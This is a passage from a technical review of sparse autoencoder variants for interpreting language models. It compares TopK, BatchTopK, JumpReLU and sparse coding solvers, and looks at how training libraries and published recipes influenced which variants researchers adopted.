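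McDougall and colleagues also had new reasons to use JumpReLU. It let them aim for a chosen L0 and add a separate penalty on latents that fire very often, a problem that had worried Goodfire. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the DeepMind team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, but other researchers will go on using the weights, so DeepMind may still influence which variant they choose.

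The Qwen-Scope report explains why the team wanted SAEs but gives no reason for using TopK, which the team combined with an auxiliary loss taken from Gao and colleagues. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives only a brief reason, that BatchTopK and JumpReLU are both "considered SOTA" (state of the art). Readers can't tell from either statement whether the researchers had compared the variants or had adopted what others around them were using.

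### What smaller projects trained

Several recent papers name the library that their authors used, and the variant usually matches what that library makes easiest.

| Paper | Library | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions* | sparsify | TopK |
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | dictionary_learning | BatchTopK |
| *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* | Overcomplete | BatchTopK |

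*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the closest link between a library and a choice of variant. The researchers trained SAEs on two Qwen3 models with sparsify's default configuration, without tuning it for either model. They used the library's default dataset and a k of 192, the value in the example commands in EleutherAI's guide. They probably did not choose TopK separately from sparsify. The paper was published in January 2026, months before Qwen-Scope, so they could not have downloaded that release instead.

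*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses dictionary_learning through *SAEBench*. To change how an SAE scores its latents, the paper starts from OpenAI's TopK recipe, with the BatchTopK rule in place of the original one. The developers of dictionary_learning designed it for this kind of work. The paper shows that a convenient trainer can become the starting point for new variants, which then inherit its defaults.

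The third paper's choice is harder to explain by convenience alone. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used Overcomplete's BatchTopK code for all its SAEs, including those for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both models already had large public sets of SAEs, but the Gemma set was trained with JumpReLU and the Llama set with TopK, so using them to compare the models would have mixed two training methods. The aim was presumably to have SAEs that differed only in the model, which required code to train new ones.

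These papers are not a random sample, so they don't show how common each combination is. They also don't establish whether the library influenced the choice of method or the reverse. A researcher who has already decided on TopK has a good reason to pick sparsify. Only the first paper, which uses the library's defaults throughout, makes it likely that the choice of library came first.

Plain TopK remains in use at the end of 2026. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) trains TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, using the two remedies for dead latents that Gao and colleagues introduced. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) also uses TopK by default and trains other variants to check its results.

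### What the libraries recommend

The SAELens guide goes further than the other libraries in telling users what to train. It puts a label at the head of its instructions for each variant:

| Variant | Label | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | State of the art | Easy to train |
| JumpReLU | State of the art | Possibly better than BatchTopK, but harder to train |
| Matryoshka | State of the art | Requires some understanding to train well |
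| ReLU with L1 | Legacy | A good starting point for learning about SAEs |
| TopK | Legacy | Use BatchTopK or JumpReLU instead |
| Gated | Legacy | Use BatchTopK or JumpReLU instead |
| Matching pursuit | Research | Mainly for people who study new designs |

The labels were in place by April 2026, but the guide doesn't give the date the maintainers added them. They can't have caused the shift of 2024, because for most of that year the library could not train TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. The JumpReLU label also seems to follow existing practice, since the guide cites the variant's use by Anthropic and the makers of Gemma Scope as support.

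*Sparse but Wrong* called BatchTopK and JumpReLU state of the art in August 2025. The same team wrote that paper and the forum post on Anthropic's JumpReLU method, and contributed code to SAELens. The labels may therefore have begun as the opinion of a fairly small group that writes the library and publishes papers with it. They could still be right, but a newcomer who finds the same judgement in the guide and in a paper may not be seeing two independent opinions.

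Calling TopK a legacy design overstates the benchmark results. The advice to switch is still reasonable, because the user sets k in both cases and loses little by switching. Researchers still used TopK in the two November papers, though they may have trained with other libraries or started their work before they saw the label.

The guide describes L1 SAEs as legacy, but its first complete training script trains one, on a tiny model that writes children's stories. It also suggests copying settings from published SAEs, and links to an L1 SAE for Gemma 2B as an example. On the library's front page, however, the first example of loading an SAE uses Gemma Scope, whose SAEs are JumpReLU.

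The developers of dictionary_learning recommend BatchTopK as a good default. Their recommendation mentions a Matryoshka trainer, so it dates from late December 2024 at the earliest. The paper on BatchTopK had just come out, and the fuller version of *SAEBench*, which included BatchTopK, was either under way or finished. Some of the developers were running that benchmark, so they may have known its results before others did. The recommendation probably came early enough to affect what small teams trained in 2025.

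EleutherAI recommends TopK by making it the default activation function in sparsify. Its guide mentions only one alternative, GroupMax, which is experimental. Users who keep the default get TopK without having to be persuaded of its merits, even after opinion has changed elsewhere. By 2026, two of the libraries in effect had opposite recommendations about TopK.

### Variants that had code but few users

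In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. She argues, for example, that the programming languages LISP and Prolog favoured symbolic AI over neural networks. Her essay relies on historical cases and doesn't measure how much difference software makes. In 2012, Patrick Vandewalle found that image-processing papers with shared code tended to receive more citations, but this doesn't show that sharing code caused the citations, because better papers may also be more likely to come with code. The same could be true of SAE variants, so it is useful to look at those that became popular without shared code or remained unpopular despite having it.

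SAELens and dictionary_learning both included code for training Gated SAEs, but none of the large releases used the variant. DeepMind, which invented it, had moved on to JumpReLU by the time it trained Gemma Scope. If DeepMind had trained that release three months earlier, Gated SAEs might now be the variant most people download.

Recent papers mostly use Gated SAEs as a comparison, if they include them at all. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trains them as controls. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, but not Gated SAEs. A few researchers still develop the design, as in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

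The evidence against Gated SAEs was always weaker than their disappearance from use suggests. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that published comparisons of Gated and TopK SAEs differ in how they match SAE sizes, measure fidelity and handle dead latents. Their results also conflict on how many latents die.

The difficulty of tuning may have contributed more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* needed penalties from 1 on Llama 3.1 8B to about 22 on Gemma 2 9B to bring L0 in its Gated SAEs near a target of 64, and L0 still ranged from about 46 to 71. Its BatchTopK SAEs stayed between about 63 and 65 without a penalty to adjust. A researcher with working trainers for both variants would have had an obvious reason to prefer BatchTopK.

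The dictionary_learning library included a p-anneal trainer partly because some of its developers had invented the method, so the trainer's existence is weak evidence of demand. None of the large releases used p-anneal, and SAELens has no trainer for it. The L1 trainer in SAELens lets users change the penalty's exponent, for example to 0.7, but the exponent then stays fixed, whereas p-anneal lowers it during training.

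By March 2025, p-anneal's poor reconstruction in *SAEBench* gave researchers another good reason to avoid it. Its low use before then is harder to explain, because its inventors had supplied code and nobody had yet published a broad comparison in which it did poorly. However, researchers still had to tune an exponent schedule and a penalty, and no large laboratory had released weights for it.

Glen Taggart published code for ProLU in 2024, but the SAELens guide lists no ProLU trainer, and few people seem to have used the variant. Library maintainers had little reason to add it after it performed poorly in OpenAI's tests of June 2024, so the lack of library support may not be what limited its use.

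Bussmann and colleagues' forum post, *BatchTopK*, treated ProLU and JumpReLU as the same rule for which latents fire. Researchers who load Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, are therefore using the rule that Taggart proposed as ProLU. DeepMind trained these SAEs with a method it had tested more thoroughly than Taggart had tested his, and released hundreds of them.

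## How the training recipe and its code affected the use of JumpReLU

JumpReLU's activation rule, which gives each latent its own threshold, has stayed the same since July 2024, but the methods for training the thresholds and the set of libraries that implement them have changed. This makes JumpReLU a useful case for separating the effect of training code from the merits of an SAE's design.

Both main libraries had trainers for DeepMind's original recipe by February 2025. Anthropic published a different recipe without code in January 2025, and a developer added it to SAELens later that year.

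### How the original recipe trains a threshold

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

Each active latent adds λ to the loss, however large the latent is, so the penalty causes no shrinkage. In the earlier example, with an input of size 1.0, a single latent and λ = 0.4, an L1 penalty led to a latent of 0.8. With the new loss, the best value is exactly 1.0, which reconstructs the input perfectly and gives a loss of 0.4, compared with a squared error of 1.0 if the latent stays off. Staying off gives a lower loss only for inputs smaller than √0.4, so the ideal threshold is about 0.63.

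Ordinary gradient descent can't find that threshold because the loss has zero slope with respect to it. For example, if a latent's pre-activation is 0.80 and its threshold is 0.50, raising the threshold to 0.51 changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. The sparsity penalty also has zero slope with respect to the other weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train those weights on reconstruction alone and control sparsity only through the thresholds.

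Their solution uses the average loss over all tokens, which does change smoothly. When a threshold rises a little, a small share of tokens drops below it. Each of those tokens saves λ but adds some reconstruction error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

(average added error at the threshold − λ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, meaning the share of tokens per unit of pre-activation. Training raises the threshold if the added error is below λ and lowers it if the error is above λ.

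The trainer has to estimate this slope from one batch of N tokens at a time. The straight-through estimator uses only the tokens whose pre-activations fall in the window set by the bandwidth, ε:

slope ≈ (1 / Nε) × the sum of (added error − λ) over the tokens in the window

A wider window makes the estimate less noisy because it includes more tokens, but also more biased because some of those tokens are far from the threshold.

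### Why the original recipe can be slow

The table compares DeepMind's bandwidth with one 50 times as wide, assuming a density of 0.1 per unit near a threshold and DeepMind's batch size of 4,096 tokens.

| Bandwidth | Average tokens in the window | Batches with no token in the window | Typical error in the estimated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | About two thirds | 156% |
| 0.05 | 20 | Almost none | 22% |

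The expected slope is about the same in both rows, because the estimator divides by the bandwidth. But with the narrow window, most batches provide no information about this threshold, and a batch with one token in the window overestimates the density by a factor of 2.4.

Google DeepMind's researchers knew about the noise. One of them wrote in a reply to readers that hardly any activations fell in the window, even for the most frequent latents, yet the SAEs seemed to train well. The researcher attributed this to each step moving a threshold only slightly, so that the noise averages out over many steps. Larger batches and momentum, which should both have reduced the noise, didn't help much when the team kept the number of tokens fixed.

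Averaging over many steps takes many tokens. DeepMind trained each of its SAEs on 8 billion tokens, or nearly 2 million steps. A small team that stopped after 500 million tokens would have trained for about 122,000 steps at the same batch size.

The starting threshold also matters because thresholds change slowly during training. The paper's pseudocode trains the logarithm of each threshold, and with steady gradients the optimizer changes that logarithm by roughly the learning rate at each step. At DeepMind's learning rate of 0.00007, a tenfold rise in a threshold takes about 33,000 steps, or 135 million tokens, and would take longer with noisy gradients.

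The effect of a bandwidth of 0.001 also depends on the scale of the activations. DeepMind scaled them to a mean squared length of one, while Anthropic scales them to an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries in the activation vector. For GPT-2 small, with 768 entries, that makes them about 28 times as large. Pre-activations spread out by a similar factor, so in the example above, a window of 0.001 would catch roughly one token every 70 batches. Someone who copied DeepMind's bandwidth but used a different scale could easily have concluded that JumpReLU didn't work.

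### Anthropic's recipe

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, kept JumpReLU's activation function and changed most of the training around it:

1. They scale the activations to an average length of √n, so that a given λ has a similar effect on language models of different sizes.
2. They start with far too many active latents. In an SAE with m latents, they set the encoder's offsets so that each latent fires on 10,000/m of the inputs, which makes about 10,000 latents active at once.
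3. They replace the count of active latents with a smooth penalty, tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖), where fᵢ is the latent and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its decoder column.
4. They add a very small penalty, the pre-activation loss, on latents that don't fire. The further a latent is below its threshold, the larger the penalty. This gives dead latents a way back, and the team found it extremely helpful.
5. They use a bandwidth of 2.
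6. They raise λ from zero to its final value over the whole of training, so the SAE becomes sparser gradually. The learning rate falls to zero over the last fifth of training.

The tanh penalty is a compromise between the L1 penalty and the count. These are the costs of one active latent when λ is 1 and the decoder column has length one:

| Size of the latent | L1 | Count | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
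| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The tanh penalty is nearly the same for every activation above about 1.0, so it barely shrinks strong activations. Below that, the penalty rises with the activation, which pushes weak activations towards zero. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had studied the idea earlier, in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*, as a remedy for shrinkage, which they suspected was one reason their SAEs recovered less of the model's performance than they had hoped.

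The slope probably explains much of the difference in how the two recipes behave. DeepMind's penalty acts only on the thresholds, and only through the few tokens in each window, while Anthropic's also acts on the encoder, through every weakly active latent in the batch. Anthropic's window is also wider. On GPT-2 small's activations, Anthropic's bandwidth of 2 would correspond to roughly 0.07 on DeepMind's scale, about 70 times DeepMind's setting.

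The two laboratories disagreed about which parameters the estimator should train. Google DeepMind found that using it for only the thresholds worked better than using it for the other weights too. Conerly and colleagues let the gradients reach all the weights. They also made several other changes and said they had not extensively tested the individual choices, so it is unclear which ones matter.

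They published no code and no comparison with other recipes, but they hoped the description would be a useful starting point for other groups. Anyone who implemented it from the text had to make some guesses:

- The description defines t as the logarithm of the threshold and then starts t at 0.1. Read literally, this gives a threshold of about 1.1, but the example in SAELens uses 0.1.
- The formula for the pre-activation loss contains the latent's output, which is zero for every latent that doesn't fire. As written, it would give the encoder no reason to raise a dead latent's pre-activation. The version in *Sparse but Wrong* uses the pre-activation instead, which fits the name of the loss.
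- An earlier version of the page gave the wrong range for the decoder's starting weights. For a vector with 768 entries, they would have been 28 times too small.

DeepMind's pseudocode had similar problems. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thanked two readers for finding errors in an earlier version. One was Tom Conerly, the first author of Anthropic's recipe. With working code, readers could have settled all of these questions by running it.

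### Why few people used either recipe

Chanin reported in 2025 that the original version of JumpReLU needed about 2 billion training tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 hardly fell and raising the penalty seemed to do nothing, so the training looked broken. Chanin never got the original recipe to work on small artificial datasets.

On this account, researchers largely ignored Anthropic's recipe when it came out. It had no sample code, benchmarks or theoretical justification, the two main libraries already had DeepMind's version, and most people were content with BatchTopK. Chanin tried the new recipe only because a paper required a comparison between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The recipe worked with far fewer tokens, changing the penalty changed L0, and it also worked on artificial data. The team then added it to SAELens, at least seven months after Anthropic had described it.

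The missing code partly explains the delay, but Anthropic had also given readers no evidence that the recipe was better. A researcher who already had a working BatchTopK trainer had little reason to spend days implementing an untested alternative. The person who finally wrote the public code did so because they needed the method, so in this case demand came before the code, even if the code then made the recipe easier for others to use.

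Chanin's difficulties with the original recipe are one developer's experience, and other results suggest that JumpReLU does not strictly require 2 billion training tokens. Bussmann and colleagues reached L0 values as low as 16 after 1 billion tokens, and the *SAEBench* team got good reconstruction after only 500 million. Their training code or the scale of their activations may have suited the method better.

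Other developers offer some indirect support. Karvonen also preferred BatchTopK as a default, but didn't say that JumpReLU was hard to train. The SAELens guide advises using at least 2 billion tokens with the original loss, but Chanin helps maintain the library, so this may be the same experience reported twice.

If the account is right, the main burden was time rather than money. Karvonen's estimate of six hours and $1.20 for six SAEs assumed 200 million tokens. At the same rate, 2 billion tokens would take 60 hours and cost about $12. A user would wait more than a day to find out whether a new value of λ had any effect, whereas with BatchTopK they could choose the sparsity directly by setting k.

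Difficulty of training is a good reason to avoid a method, whether or not its code is available. Like reconstruction error, it is evidence about the method, especially for people with one graphics card. But JumpReLU's difficulty came at least partly from the recipe, since Chanin found the same activation function easy to train with a different loss. Researchers who gave up on JumpReLU in early 2025 therefore had much more reason to reject DeepMind's recipe at their scale than to reject JumpReLU itself.

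### How the new recipe compares with BatchTopK

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published the comparison in *Sparse but Wrong*. They trained BatchTopK SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, the latter with Anthropic's recipe, on 1 billion tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They then tested how well 16 latents could predict the labels in more than 100 classification tasks.

The two variants did similarly poorly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. The paper also reports the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which it uses as a warning sign that latents are mixing several features. This similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At higher L0, it rose much less for JumpReLU.

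Their explanation is that BatchTopK has to use one threshold for every latent. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to be getting cleaner while others mixed more features, as one would expect if the shared threshold were too high for some and too low for others. JumpReLU can adjust each latent's threshold separately, and its thresholds varied more as L0 rose.

For most users in 2025, this was a weak reason to switch. The paper found that most public SAEs had an L0 below 100, where the two variants behaved alike. It argues that this is too low and that the best L0 for layer 12 is around 200 to 250. Anyone who accepts that argument has more reason to care about JumpReLU's advantage, but the advantage was largest at L0 values well above that range.

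On their artificial dataset, which had an average of 11 active features per input, a wide range of penalties gave JumpReLU SAEs an L0 close to 11. BatchTopK users have to choose k without knowing the right value, and if k is too low, the latents mix correlated features. So JumpReLU may need less careful tuning than BatchTopK to find the right L0.

The comparison doesn't show how much Anthropic's recipe improved JumpReLU, because it included no SAEs trained with DeepMind's recipe. Its training runs also departed from Anthropic's instructions by raising the penalty over only the first 100 million tokens and keeping the learning rate constant.

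### Whether use rose after the code appeared

If missing code had been the main obstacle to using Anthropic's recipe, its use should have grown once SAELens supported it. The clearest example of its use is *Sparse but Wrong*, which comes from the team that wrote the code.

One sign of interest outside SAELens is that the OpenMOSS group's library, llamascopium, uses a default bandwidth of 2.0 for JumpReLU. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models* cites Anthropic's January 2025 update for this value. The library also scales activations to an average length of √n. *Sparse Dictionary Models* is undated, so OpenMOSS may have adopted these settings before SAELens did. JumpReLU isn't the library's default activation function. OpenMOSS's tutorial, *Train SAEs*, notes that modern SAEs often use JumpReLU or BatchTopK, but uses ReLU for simplicity.

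Other researchers kept using the original recipe. *Resurrecting the Salmon*, an August 2025 paper on SAEs for specific subject areas, used JumpReLU with DeepMind's loss. SAELens added the alternative at about the time the paper appeared, so there may have been no convenient way to try it. The team that trained the 2026 SAEs for Qwen3 could have used the alternative but kept DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001. They had enough compute for long training runs, so an easier recipe would have mattered less to them.

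These cases don't show a general rise in the use of JumpReLU, but there are too few of them to rule one out among small teams, whose training settings are much harder to trace.

### How library code changes what a variant's name means

Even within one library, "JumpReLU" now refers to several training methods, and the default settings depend on the version. Version 6 of SAELens, which was out by September 2025, raised the default bandwidth fiftyfold, from 0.001 to 0.05, so that SAEs would respond more during training. It also raised the default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01.

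The current SAELens guide lists DeepMind's loss as "step" and Anthropic's as "tanh". Choosing "tanh" changes only the sparsity penalty. To match Anthropic's setup, a user also has to change the bandwidth, starting threshold, activation scale and penalty warm-up, and switch on the pre-activation loss. The guide's example does all of this, but it has no setting for the encoder offsets that make 10,000 latents active at the start, which Conerly and colleagues considered important for avoiding dead latents. Someone who follows the example is therefore still training with a variation on Anthropic's recipe.

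The scale of the activations causes trouble here too. The guide's example for the original loss combines a bandwidth of 0.01 with Anthropic's scaling. On GPT-2 small, that would be equivalent to a bandwidth of about 0.0004 on DeepMind's scale, less than half of what DeepMind used. The maintainers tell users to try a larger bandwidth if L0 hasn't fallen by the end of training, but users would find this out only after a long run. This mismatch may partly explain why the original loss has a reputation for being slow in SAELens. A simple test would be to train the same SAE with both scales, adjusting the bandwidth to match.

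TopK has the same kind of ambiguity, although its activation function is simpler. *Releases* (2025) for dictionary_learning lists a correction to the auxiliary loss for dead latents. This loss trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. Unless the code treats that error as fixed, the loss also trains the active latents to leave an error that the dead latents can reconstruct.

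Suppose the input is 1.0, the active latents reconstruct 0.8 of it, and the dead latents predict 0.5 for the missing 0.2. The main loss pushes the reconstruction up towards 1.0. Without the correction, the auxiliary loss pushes it down towards 0.5, where the dead latents' prediction would be correct. At the usual weight of 1/32, the downward push is about 5% as strong as the upward one, so the error may have had little effect on the finished SAEs. It would also have been hard to notice, since training would have appeared to work. If researchers report only that they trained TopK SAEs with dictionary_learning, readers can't tell which version of the loss they used.

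## Sparse coding solvers used in place of the encoder

TopK, JumpReLU and the other variants compute their latents with an amortized encoder, a learned function that outputs the sparse code in one pass. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience had long used sparse coding solvers, which find the code for each input step by step. A solver works with the same kind of dictionary as an SAE, so it is an obvious alternative to the encoder, but few language model researchers tried one before 2025.

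### How the solvers work

A solver takes a fixed dictionary D and an input x, and looks for the code f that minimizes

½‖x − Df‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

with every latent at zero or above. This is almost the training loss of an L1 SAE. The difference is that SAE training adjusts the encoder's weights to make the loss low on average, while a solver adjusts f itself for each input. Another form of the problem replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. Finding the best combination under such a limit is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for every case, so solvers settle for approximate answers.

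Most of the difficulty comes from directions that overlap. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (1, 0), the same as the first direction. An encoder tied to the dictionary uses the directions as its weights, so it scores each one by its dot product with the input, which gives 1 and 0.8. Any cut-off below 0.8 lets both latents fire, and the reconstruction is (1.64, 0.48).

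Matching pursuit, which dates from 1993, avoids this by choosing one direction at a time:

1. Start with a residual equal to the input.
2. Compute the dot product of every direction with the residual and choose the direction with the largest.
3. Add that dot product to the chosen latent, and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the residual is small enough or the number of steps reaches a limit.

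In the example, the solver chooses the first direction with a value of 1. This leaves a residual of (0, 0), so the solver stops and the second latent stays off. Researchers call this explaining away, because the first latent already accounts for everything that made the second look relevant.

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, adjusts all the latents together. Each step is

f ← ReLU(f + ηDᵀ(x − Df) − ηλ)

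where η is the step size. The step moves every latent in the direction that reduces the error, subtracts a small constant, and sets negative values to zero. With η = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and both latents starting at zero, the first step gives 0.45 and 0.35, so both fire. As the first latent grows, less error remains for the second to correct. The second falls to zero at step 21, and the first settles at 0.9. (The missing 0.1 is shrinkage from the L1 penalty.) FISTA is a faster version that starts each step from a point slightly further along the path the code has been following.

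The first ISTA step from zero is ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ), which is a ReLU encoder with weights tied to the dictionary. A ReLU SAE therefore resembles ISTA stopped after one step, with learned weights. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes this comparison and also compares a TopK encoder to one step of a related solver that keeps values above a cut-off without shrinking them. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), the best code also requires active latents to suppress the latents that overlap with them. One-pass SAEs lack the connections between latents that would do this, but they don't need them if the dictionary directions are perpendicular.

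### The amortization gap

A learned encoder can use different weights from its dictionary. In the example, it could score the second latent with the weights (0, 1.67) instead of (0.8, 0.6). The score would be zero for the input (1, 0) and correct for every mixture of the two directions. This works because the example has only as many directions as dimensions, whereas an SAE usually has many more directions than dimensions.

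O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that no one-pass ReLU encoder can recover every sparse code when features outnumber dimensions, even where a sparse coding solver could. The resulting shortfall between the encoder's code and the best available one is called the amortization gap.

The proof needs only inputs with one or two active features. When feature A is active alone, latent B must stay off, so its pre-activation must be zero or negative. When feature B is active alone, latent B's pre-activation must equal feature B's true value. When both are active, the pre-activation is the sum of those two numbers and must still equal feature B's true value, so A's contribution must be zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so each latent would have to respond to only one feature. For N features, that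 would require N independent directions in the activation vector, which is impossible because the vector has fewer than N entries.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier results showing that a one-pass encoder close to the right dictionary finds the active features for most randomly drawn codes. The proof therefore shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is on real activations.

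Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, proved a related limit on estimating the probability that a feature is present. The limit applies to ReLU, JumpReLU, the usual Gated design, and BatchTopK with its fixed threshold, but not to TopK, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on the pre-activations of all the other latents.

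One calculation suggests that the gap could matter in language models. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that, with a million features and 100 active at once, a solver could recover the features from about 920 dimensions, while a purely linear readout would need about 20,000. A typical model has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the solver but far too few for the linear readout. Both estimates are rough because they set unknown constants to one. The limit on linear readouts matters for SAEs because, according to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, activation functions such as ReLU don't raise it.

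O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with an SAE on artificial data that had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. Sparse coding that learned its own dictionary predicted the true codes more than 10% better than the SAE did, measured by mean correlation coefficient (MCC), and its dictionary was also about 10% better. The advantage was smaller when some features were much more common than others.

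They then trained three encoders, each with 16,896 latents, on 406 million tokens of GPT-2 small activations. The first was an ordinary ReLU encoder. The second had an extra hidden layer but still worked in one pass. The third was the locally competitive algorithm, a solver related to ISTA, run for 100 steps on each batch. They also ran an automated interpretability test on 500 latents per method.

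| Encoder | Reconstruction error | L0 | Dead latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| Extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Solver, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | None | About 0.6 |

The solver's latents were no easier to interpret than the ordinary SAE's. Its reconstruction error was higher, but it used about half as many latents, so the errors aren't directly comparable. The researchers suspect they trained the solver poorly and say they hadn't optimized it for the size of the experiment. The extra hidden layer gave the best result, so this experiment supports improving the one-pass encoder more than it supports replacing it with a solver.

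### Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE

The easiest way to try a solver is to keep the dictionary of a trained SAE and replace its encoder with the solver. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 and called it inference-time optimization. They used gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit that readjusts all the chosen latents after adding each new one. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, describe inference-time optimization as a quick way to evaluate and compare SAE dictionaries. It is useful for this because it removes differences between encoders from the comparison.

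Solvers have been disappointing as a way to get better codes. A solver recovered the codes better than any one-pass encoder when O'Neill and colleagues supplied the true dictionary, but it did about as well as the SAE's own encoder when the SAE had to learn the dictionary.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same with a harder test. They trained SAEs on artificial data in which certain features never occurred together, then tested the SAEs on those combinations. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. An encoder can learn to treat signs of feature 2 as evidence for feature 1, which fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3 instead.

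Running FISTA on the SAE's dictionary didn't meaningfully improve recovery, whether it started from zero or from the SAE's own code. With the true dictionary, FISTA was nearly perfect for up to 10,000 features. The SAEs had learned substantially wrong directions, so no solver could find the right code using their dictionaries.

The evidence on language models is mixed. Vafaii and colleagues summarize tests that Sun, Wang and Hu published in 2026. Extra ISTA steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs but barely changed how well their latents predicted labels. Replacing the encoder entirely with ISTA increased feature splitting in TopK SAEs on Gemma and left more dead latents in standard SAEs on Pythia. However, ISTA generally gave better results on Pythia-160M when the researchers intervened on latents to change the model's output. It also made the effects of latents on classifiers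 more selective, but Chanin advised against TPP, a test of this selectivity, in a 2026 audit.

### Learning the dictionary with a solver

If the dictionary is the main problem, a solver has to be used during training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues alternated between FISTA, which finds codes for the current dictionary, and updates that improve the dictionary for those codes. On artificial data with 100 features, the method's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples, while SAEs did not catch up even with more data. But its dictionaries got worse as the number of features grew, and at 10,000 features its MCC was only about 0.3.

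They also trained a dictionary of 16,384 directions on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A classifier using the solver's codes averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text datasets, against 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations. The solver beat TopK on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. Because the classifier could combine all the latents, this is evidence that the codes preserve more information, but it doesn't show that individual latents have clearer meanings.

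K-SVD is an older method of learning a dictionary, published in 2006:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find a sparse code for every input, for example with matching pursuit.
2. Take one direction and collect the inputs that use it. Subtract what all the other directions contribute to those inputs.
3. Replace the direction with the one that best fits the remainder, and update its latent on those inputs to match.
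4. Do the same for every other direction, then return to step 1.

K-SVD is named after singular value decomposition, the standard calculation that finds the best direction in step 3. Each update depends on the previous one, so the method is hard to spread over many processors. Earlier implementations had handled data with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples, but a single layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and a useful dictionary requires millions of samples.

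Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), at Stanford University and Waymo, published DB-KSVD, which updates many directions at once and synchronizes them afterwards. It also makes matching pursuit much faster by computing the overlaps between all pairs of directions in advance, so the program can update its table of dot products with a simple subtraction after choosing each direction. These changes reduced the running time from weeks to minutes, and encoding a sample usually takes less than a millisecond.

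DB-KSVD's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B were competitive with SAEs on six of the SAEBench metrics, and results were similar for Pythia-160M and two vision models. The researchers concluded that traditional methods can scale to this problem and that SAEs already find strong solutions to it. Two very different ways of optimizing the dictionary reached about the same quality, so the one-pass encoder may not have limited SAEs much on these tests.

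ITDA reduces computation further by building its dictionary from activations copied from the language model, which involves hardly any learning. Leask and colleagues run matching pursuit on each new activation and add it to the dictionary if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Training took an average of eight minutes for GPT-2 small, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE, and needed about 1% as many tokens. They could therefore build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a consumer graphics card, after collecting a million activations from each model.

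Each direction is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. In the 70B model, a direction copied from the token "surprising" responded to words about surprise. But the labels can be misleading. A direction copied from the word "a" responded to offers of help with homework, the context of the original prompt.

On two Pythia models, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues don't recommend it for models that already have public SAEs, but see more use for it on very large models or for comparing many models. The directions in an ITDA dictionary refer to prompts and tokens, so one can measure how similar two models are by counting the directions their dictionaries share. This measure identified the matching layers in differently initialized copies of GPT-2 medium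 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the best earlier method tested.

### The case for matching pursuit

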